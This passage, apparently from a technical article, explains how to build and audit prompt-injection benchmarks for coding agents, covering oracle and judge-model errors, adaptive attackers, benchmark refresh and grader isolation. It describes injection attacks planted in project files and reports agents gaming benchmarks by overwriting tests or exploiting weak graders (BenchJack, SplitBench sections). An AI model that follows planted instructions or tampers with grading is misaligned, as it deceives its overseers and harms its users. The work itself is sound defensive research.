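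The fourth fault was that the benchmark saved only percentages, with no record of what the agent did in each run. This hid the other three faults, so Shaw had to find them by comparing the source code with the data.

The largest correction concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its reported attack success rate was 62.8%, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded in Shaw's harness. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 runs and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of all runs, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the result. The audit discredits the old figure but doesn't show that the model is safe. The new payloads are subtler than the crude one used in most of the earlier tests, and Shaw warns that the model might still obey a cruder or better-adapted attack.

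Shaw also gave each model ten simple tool-use tasks. Gemma 4 12B, which an earlier report had described as unable to use tools, made valid calls in all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made none, so Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable rather than good.

### Checks before the first run

One audit can't show how common these faults are in attack benchmarks, but similar faults are widespread in agent benchmarks generally. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers whether only an agent with the ability under test can solve a task, whether successes are scored correctly, and whether the report discloses known weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten fell short in their reporting. The table shows some of the errors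 they measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | leaving everything unchanged passes the impossible tasks | an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | the agent can overwrite the tests | an agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | the test inputs vary too little | correctness appears 31 points too high |
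| OSWorld, browser tasks | websites changed after the benchmark's release | one agent's score appears 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing outscored a GPT-4o-based agent on τ-bench. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to test any benchmark. In an attack benchmark, it should have an attack success rate of 0% and a benign utility of 0%, and any other result indicates a fault in the benchmark.

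Shaw's harness does not start unless the payload's location exists, the legitimate task involves reading it, the environment contains everything the task needs, and the success rule refers to tools and data that exist. The rule must also not fire on legitimate work, so Shaw's scenarios specify the arguments of a call as well as the tool.

Here is how the record for the invented date-library scenario might look, with the check for each field:

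| Field | Value | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | one commit of the date library in a fixed container image | the project builds and its existing tests pass |
| Task | fix the wrong day printed for 29 February | a known fix passes the hidden tests and the unchanged code fails them |
| Payload location | contributors' guide, under "Running the tests" | the finished container contains the payload in that place |
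| Route to the payload | the issue says to follow the guide | the agent opens the guide in trial runs |
| Attack succeeded if | an empty file called "marker-7" appears in a named outside folder | creating that file by hand triggers the rule |
| Legitimate look-alike | the test suite writes temporary files to the same folder | running the test suite does not trigger the rule |

Whether an agent will reach the payload is the hardest thing to check in advance, because coding agents choose which files to open and sometimes skip the poisoned one, as in CIPR. Builders should therefore log whether the payload appeared in the text sent to the model and report how often it did alongside the attack success rate.

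A builder can check most of the other items with scripts that stand in for an agent. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) did this for ordinary programming tasks, testing each task's grading with a correct solution, an unchanged project, plausible wrong solutions and attempts to tamper with the result. An attack scenario needs a script that does only the user's task, one that does nothing, one that does something legitimate that resembles the attack, and one that carries out the payload. Only the last should count as a successful attack.

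### Comparing oracles

Each kind of oracle can miss a successful attack or report one that didn't happen.

| Oracle | Evidence | Typical false report | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trap | requests that arrive at a mock server | the agent contacts the server for another reason | data leaves by a route the trap doesn't cover |
| File-state check | files, settings and packages after the run | legitimate work leaves the same trace | the agent starts the attack but doesn't finish it |
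| Judge model | all or part of the run's record | harmless content looks suspicious | the decisive step is buried in a long record |
| Human review | all or part of the run's record | the reviewer misreads an ambiguous step | the reviewer overlooks a step |

Network traps and file checks can measure the wrong thing, even though they leave little room for interpretation. Zhu, Jin and colleagues give two examples from CVE-Bench, in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. One check passed whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the command had run, which overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. Another was meant to detect when an agent made the website contact a forbidden server, but agents could also trigger it by contacting the server directly. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

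*INFUSE* scored the same runs with programmed checks and a judge model. The average attack success rate across its 19 models was 19.6% under the judge and 15.4% under the checks. The two methods disagreed on 10.8% of runs. In about three quarters of the disagreements, only the judge flagged an attack, and in a sample these were mostly cases where the agent had begun to obey but had not finished. In the rest, only the checks flagged an attack, usually because ordinary work happened to match the pattern they were written to detect.

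The choice of oracle can therefore reverse a comparison. GPT-5.4 had a lower attack success rate than Llama 3.1 8B when scored by the judge (12.6% versus 22.0%), but a higher one when scored by the checks (19.6% versus 13.9%). The two methods disagree partly because they count different things as success, so a benchmark should report attempted and completed attacks separately.

Judge models work best on narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with people on points such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions over a whole session. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses programmed checks of tool calls where it can. When the outcome is free text, its judge sees only the relevant passage, such as the body of one email, and answers a yes-or-no question three times. The majority answer is used. This design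 counts a check that crashes as false, so a broken attack check makes the agent look safe. Marking the run as invalid would be better.

Human review suits smaller studies and attacks with several steps. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), people read the records of all 1,200 runs and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole malicious objective. They also noted whether the agent's final answer told the user about the injection. In larger benchmarks, reviewers' time is better spent on a random sample and on the runs where other oracles disagree.

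### Measuring a judge model's errors

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a judge model review the records in AgentDrift, their synthetic dataset. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless records that resemble attacks, often because they contained "suspicious content". The judge was assessing each record's overall quality and also made unrelated complaints, so this isn't a clean false-positive rate. Human reviewers read 1,200 records from all categories and found that 99.6% had correct labels. They could see the existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree, but that can't explain a gap this large. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that the judge measured how suspicious a record looked.

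To measure a judge's errors, people label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. Comparing their labels with the verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of successful attacks it recognises, and its specificity, the share of failed attacks it correctly labels as failures. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out for judges in general. If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every attack a failure is right 98% of the time.

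The two error rates determine how far the judge's figure will be from the truth:

Reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

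Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 2% of attacks really succeed, the measured success rate will average 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If 60% succeed, it will average 56%. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high on average when the true rate is below about 33%, and too low when it is above that.

The correction has its own uncertainty, because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. Write p for the reported rate, θ for the corrected rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. If the judge scored n runs, and people labelled m₁ successful and m₀ failed attacks, the standard error is approximately:

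√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)

In the 2% example, with 1,000 judged runs and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. Judging a million runs would only reduce it to 2.5 points. Using the same 200 human labels on randomly chosen runs, without the judge, would give a standard error of 1.0 point. A judge model is therefore a poor way to measure rare successes unless its specificity is very close to 100%.

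The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample and in the test. Zhu and colleagues call the judge that counted warnings in CIPR unbiased because its six errors in the sample cancelled out. About 10% of the runs in that sample contained a warning, and the errors wouldn't cancel at other warning rates. In the sample, the judge had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.3%. On those figures, the 34.9% warning rate for installation tasks should be about 40%, while the 1.3% rate for bug fixes could consist entirely of false reports. Six errors are too few for precise corrections but enough to cast doubt on small differences between tasks.

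Specificity can also vary with the type of harmless content, as AgentDrift's look-alikes suggest, so the human-labelled sample should include look-alikes and examples from every threat class.

Using several judges can improve scoring. On 219 *INFUSE* runs labelled by people, the majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with the human labels more closely (kappa 0.92) than the single judge used for the main results did (0.53). The single judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people saw the agent comply. Almost half the sample came from runs on which the three models had disagreed, so the single judge probably does better on ordinary runs. When it scored 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict for 90.2% of them.

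### Agents that can reach the grading code

Even an accurate oracle is unreliable if the agent can change it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. In the most damaging cases, the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader relied on output that the agent's code could alter.

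Repairs worked only in benchmarks whose original design was sound. Patches stopped almost all the first exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones in several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. In four benchmarks that already kept the agent and the grader well separated, three rounds of repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. The team also offers a 30-question checklist to use before releasing a benchmark.

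This affects attack benchmarks in two ways. An agent that tampers with the grading of its legitimate tasks will appear more useful than it is. A planted payload runs in the same container as the agent, so it could disable an attack check that runs there too.

Houlamy and colleagues address the first problem with SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. It proceeds in four steps:

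1. The agent works in its own container, which is then shut down.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed into a fresh container.
3. The tests run there and return only the values that the agent's code produced.
4. A program outside the container, which alone holds the expected answers, compares the values and gives the verdict.

Code that takes over the second container can claim success, but the claim has no effect without the right values.

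The team converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and SplitBench's results matched those of the original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. They then had an agent try to pass each task without solving it. Of the 307 completed attempts, 64 succeeded, none through a flaw in SplitBench itself. Weak tests in the original tasks allowed 47 of these, and published answers allowed 12. In three more, the agent's code produced the expected values without the required solution, and the other two exploited mistakes made in converting the tasks. The agent's instructions prohibited trying to escape the container or attack the network controls, so the result provides little evidence about those routes.

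SplitBench can't currently score most injection attacks, because it examines the files the agent leaves behind and the harm may be a network request. An attack benchmark would need to record requests and file changes during the run, using software outside the agent's container. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of outside monitoring.

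They also recommend canaries, random values hidden in places that an agent has no legitimate reason to read. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the agent has seen something it shouldn't have, and its score can't be trusted. In an attack benchmark, a canary could sit beside the payload list or the oracle's code. It must differ from any secret that the payload asks the agent to steal, because the agent may come across that secret during normal work. A different canary in each place would also show where the leak occurred. An output without canaries is only weak evidence that the agent read none of these files, since an agent can read a file without repeating its contents.

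### What it takes to repeat a result

Repeating a test requires the same starting conditions, and checking the original result requires a record of what happened.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Container images and their hashes | starting with the same software, even after packages change online |
| Commit hashes for the repositories, harness and oracle | using the same code, payloads and scoring rules |
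| Exact model version, provider, settings and date | knowing which model produced the result |
| Harness version, prompts, permissions and limits on time and cost | giving the agent the same tools and opportunities |
| Random seeds | recreating the same order of scenarios and generated test inputs |
| Every repeated run, including failed and invalid ones | seeing how much results vary |
| Full traces of tool calls, arguments, results and guard decisions | finding errors and applying a corrected success rule |

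Shaw's harness saves most of this automatically. Each trace also contains the scenario's success rule, so other people can recalculate the result without rerunning the agent. Shaw used this to compare two scoring rules on the same 258 runs. Traces from real projects may contain passwords or personal data, which the builder has to remove before publishing the traces.

Audits should record cost limits because their effects can be mistaken for security. In *INFUSE*, the judge reported an attack success rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the paper warns against reading this as robustness because many runs stopped at the spending cap.

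Attack success also depends on the harness version. *INFUSE* took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple harness and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex with the same models, and only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The harness probably accounts for only part of this drop, because each attack had succeeded in a single run and some would have failed if repeated in the original harness.

Fixing the seed doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable, so each agent should be run several times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 118 of the 180 SplitBench tasks in one run and 125 in the next, with the same grader and settings. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest reporting the variance, the worst result and how often serious failures occur, as well as the average. An agent with a good average can still do a lot of damage if it leaks a key in one run out of ten.

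Some results become impossible to repeat when a company withdraws a hosted model. *INFUSE* reports an 18.5% success rate for 519 attacks against Claude 3 Haiku, but the model became unavailable before the team could run the tasks without attacks. The model completed 24.7% of tasks under attack. Without a baseline, the team can't tell how much the attacks disrupted its work.

With full traces, researchers can rescore a withdrawn model's old runs, correct the statistics and look for undelivered payloads. They can't try a new attack on that model, add a missing control or check whether a surprising result repeats. Builders can limit the effect of a withdrawal by running attacks and attack-free controls in the same period, and by including at least one open-weight model, which anyone can store and run later. Rerunning the open-weight model can show whether the harness still behaves as it did,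 but it can't replace results from the withdrawn model.

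## Fixed scenario sets and attackers who adapt

A benchmark's score can be a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve, even if the benchmark delivers every payload, scores every run correctly and keeps its test set secret. A held-out test set estimates how well a system copes with attacks like those the benchmark's builders collected, but a real attacker can study the defence first, try several attacks and keep the one that works.

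### An average and a maximum

Write q(a) for the share of attack a among attacks of the kind the builders collected, and s(a) for the probability that it succeeds against the system. Then:

Average success rate = sum over attacks of q(a) × s(a)

Worst case within budget B = the largest s(a) among the attacks that an attacker can find with budget B

A random sample of scenarios estimates the average attack success rate but may miss the highest. Suppose there are 100 equally common attacks, of which 98 never succeed and two succeed 90% of the time. The average is 1.8%, but an attacker who finds either of the two succeeds 90% of the time. A random test set of 50 of these attacks has about a 25% chance of containing neither. Attacks of a kind that nobody collected have no chance of being sampled. Testing on attack types withheld from tuning comes a little closer to the attacker's situation, but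 the benchmark's builder picks those types without searching for the defence's weak point.

The probability s(a) is an average over users' tasks, because an attacker usually plants one text without knowing who will read it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defended agent, therefore scores an attack by the number of different user requests in which it works.

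*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* shows that the share of attempts that succeed can be far lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works. In its competition, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and participants found a working attack in all 37. Attacks on every model kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of them.

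A worst-case figure means little without the number of queries the attacker was allowed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition with almost 2,000 participants. With a selection of attacks from that competition, one query made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

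Repeating an attack also helps the attacker, though more for some goals than others. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have reached almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing.

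### Perfect scores from a simple filter

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two simple filters on four public benchmarks. One removes unnecessary data from what the agent sends to its tools. The other, the Sanitizer, is a language model that rewrites each tool's output without anything that looks like a planted instruction. The Sanitizer worked better alone than with the other filter. These are its results with GPT-4o as the agent:

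| Benchmark | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, Sanitizer | Attack-free tasks completed, no filter | Attack-free tasks completed, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

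Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but they achieve it on only two and come close on InjecAgent. They attribute the remaining 16.3% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench to its scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool is harmless.

One study concludes that Agent Security Bench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent are too easy and partly broken. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them. Without this step, attack success against an agent with no filter fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, lower than the filtered agent's rate on the original benchmark. An agent could also get a perfect task score by calling every available tool, as one Llama model did. In AgentDojo, some payloads overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill,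 and some checks marked a completed task as failed because the agent had sent one extra message. Fixing these faults raised task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, and its "enhanced" attacks worked less often than its basic ones.

The paper's guidelines for future benchmarks follow from these faults:

- Leave the choice of tools and the planning to the agent.
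- Plant the payload without deleting anything the task needs.
- Check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, including whether it used tools in the right order.
- Report attack success together with task completion, both with and without attacks.
- Include stronger attacks that adapt to the defence.

To test the last point, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The benchmark's own attacks never succeeded. A second set of fixed attacks, written for the study, raised the success rate to 12.5%, and attacks that a language model revised over ten rounds raised it to 30%. For PromptArmor, another filter, the rates after each stage were 8%, 72% and 75.5%. A benchmark that added new fixed attacks but no adaptive ones would therefore have revealed most of PromptArmor's weakness but less than half of the Sanitizer's.

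The result is not unusual. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### The case for fixed, refreshed and live tests

Fixed sets are still worth keeping because they take few resources to run and can be repeated. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run adaptive attacks on only 40. Ma and colleagues also point out that when people guide the search for attacks, nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

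A fixed set also makes it possible to compare older models with later ones. The competition's organisers kept a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were included because they had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none because they had succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. But each model contributed at most nine attacks for each of 41 scenarios, or 369 in total. Even if all 369 are left out, the success rate is at least 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro clearly resists these old attacks better, but the result doesn't show how well it would resist attacks designed for it.

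Fixed scenario sets go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers used intrusion-detection data from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years of its release. They propose that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as the real world does. Their article concerns agents that do security work, but the idea applies equally to injection tests, where benchmark developers would drop carriers that agents no longer read and add new ones as they come into use.

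The choice of attacks in the set matters as much as their age. In the competition's reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of the rerun attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A refreshed set built mainly from attacks on weak models would soon stop distinguishing between strong ones.

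The tasks need refreshing too. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for "static" tasks, which the user's prompt specifies completely. All five benchmarks they reviewed have this limitation and use template attacks. A defence can do well on static tasks by making the agent ignore whatever it reads along the way, but a coding agent has to read and follow a project's setup instructions to do its job. By their count, 34 of 41 published defences can't handle tasks that require following such instructions.

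Static tasks can understate how much a defence interferes with an agent's work. Ma and colleagues found that Progent, a defence that restricts the tools an agent may use, lowered task completion on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points. On the survey's own benchmark, where the next step depends on what the agent finds, agents with Progent completed fewer than 30% of their tasks. The two teams may have configured Progent differently, but a gap this large suggests that new payloads alone would not keep a benchmark realistic.

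Live tests, such as competitions and bug bounties, reward people for breaking current systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them especially for models that already resist known attacks. However, nobody controls the attackers' effort. Participants in the 2026 competition could choose their targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Testing on systems in real use can also cause damage. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a live set drawn from recent material.

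### A frozen core with dated additions

A benchmark for coding agents could keep a fixed core of a few hundred scenarios and add a dated set every six or twelve months, with new seeds, repositories, carriers and tasks. The builder would report a separate score for each set, using the core to track whether systems are improving against the same attacks and the newest set to measure how they cope with current ones.

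When a new set replaces an older one, some systems need to run on both so that readers can compare old and new scores. Price statisticians do much the same when they replace a product in the basket and record both prices in the same month. For attack success rates, the builder can measure how far each system's log-odds move:

Log-odds of p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Shift = log-odds on the new set − log-odds on the old set

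Unlike adding or subtracting percentage points, shifting the log-odds can't push a rate below 0% or above 100%. The following numbers are invented.

| System | Attack success, 2026 set | Attack success, 2027 set | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 0.54 |
| B | 10% | 16% | 0.54 |
| C | 5% | 8% | 0.50 |

The average shift is 0.53. If a company has withdrawn a fourth system that scored 15% on the 2026 set, adding the shift to its log-odds gives an estimate of about 23% for the 2027 set. With 200 independent attacks in each set, sampling error in the shift alone gives this estimate a range of about 17% to 30%. The range widens to about 14% to 36% if the three systems tend to fail on the same attacks. Systems with a rate of 0% can't be used for linking because their log-odds are infinite.

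Suppose a fifth system, a recently tuned guard, lets through 2% of the 2026 attacks and 25% of the 2027 attacks. Its shift is 2.8, far more than the others', so a general rise in difficulty can't fully explain it. The guard's developers have probably tuned it on the 2026 attacks or similar ones, which makes its 2026 score a poor guide to how it handles current attacks. The comparison should include at least one linking system that is older than both sets, such as an open-weight model that nobody has modified since. Its developers can't have tuned it on either set, so its shift reflects only the difference in difficulty.

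### An adaptive test with a stated budget

The third part of the benchmark is a search for attacks that work against one particular system. Four published tests show how much the conditions of such a search can vary.

| Adaptive test | Who looks for attacks | Budget | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | a language model | six revisions per target | the number of successes |
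| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, final stage | a language model | ten revisions | knowledge of the defence and its feedback |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 people | three weeks, over 271,000 attempts in total, $40,000 in prizes | the conversation so far, the target action and the agent's response |
| CAISI | US and UK government testers | not stated | a random sample of the user tasks |

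The search method matters as well as the budget. Ma and colleagues gave their own method and four earlier ones the same number of runs against an undefended agent. Their method had a success rate of 52.4%, and the best of the others had 23.1%. A report on an adaptive test should therefore name the search method and any model that wrote the attacks. It should also give the number of queries, the cost, the hours people spent, what they knew about the defence and when they stopped.

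Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using money as a rough measure of security. In their example, a test environment is effectively secure if an agent with a budget of $10,000 can't break into it. A guard's developers could make a similar claim, but they should also give the number of attempts, because $10,000 will buy more attempts as models get cheaper. Reporting attackers' success after one, ten and 100 attempts also helps. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results for coding after one and 200 attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gives a single score from a test of known attacks on connectors (links to outside services). Readers can't tell from these figures which model is harder to attack.

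Adaptive tests need their own data split, because an attack refined on ten tasks may succeed more often on those ten than on others. CAISI's testers developed attacks on some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks and measured them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The 81% is therefore not just a result of fitting the attack to particular tasks.

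A search for attacks can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the strongest attack it finds. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method that protects agents against injections, tested its models with an automated attacker that never made any progress in most configurations. The paper does not report this as evidence of robustness, because the search itself may have failed. In a few of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, the adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed ones, partly because their method had to produce something new, whereas an actual attacker would reuse the old attack.

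Some defences hold up better than others against adaptive attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but let through 28.0% of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks. Progent let through only 7.7% of the adaptive attacks, although PIGuard would have looked like the better choice on the standard set alone.

### Keeping results and attacks apart

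The results of an adaptive test do not belong in the stratified estimate, because that estimate relies on scenarios chosen without regard to whether the attack succeeds, and an adaptive search keeps attacks because they succeed. In the invented benchmark of 300 scenarios, 28 attacks succeeded, a rate of 9.3%. If a team finds 40 more working attacks and adds them, the rate rises to 20%. If it searches for longer and adds 200 instead, the rate rises to 46%. The agent is the same in each case, so the rate mostly reflects how long the team searched, and its confidence interval would be meaningless.

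Comparing results from fixed and adaptive attacks can also mislead if they come from different cases. When He and colleagues took the most successful attack on each defence, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the first figure comes from all 420 cases and the second from 40 they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the 20-point rise may come from that selection. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much.

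Attacks found in the adaptive test shouldn't be added to the test set that will be used to evaluate the system again. Like any scenarios the developers have seen, they are now tuning data. They would also make comparisons unfair, because attacks designed to beat one guard would count against that guard more than against other guards.

The competition's organisers gave each participating company the attacks on that company's own models, and the 2,679 attacks in the frozen set come from the same pool. A company could train its next model on some of the attacks that the benchmark will use to test that model.

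Attacks that the adaptive team finds can go into the tuning set immediately. For the next dated set, people outside the tuning team can write new seeds that share a goal or carrier with these attacks but use different repositories and wording. The adaptive team must not look at the frozen core or the unused additions, and must start its search from public attacks or the tuning set. Otherwise, the examples it gives the developers could be reworded copies of scenarios in the final test.
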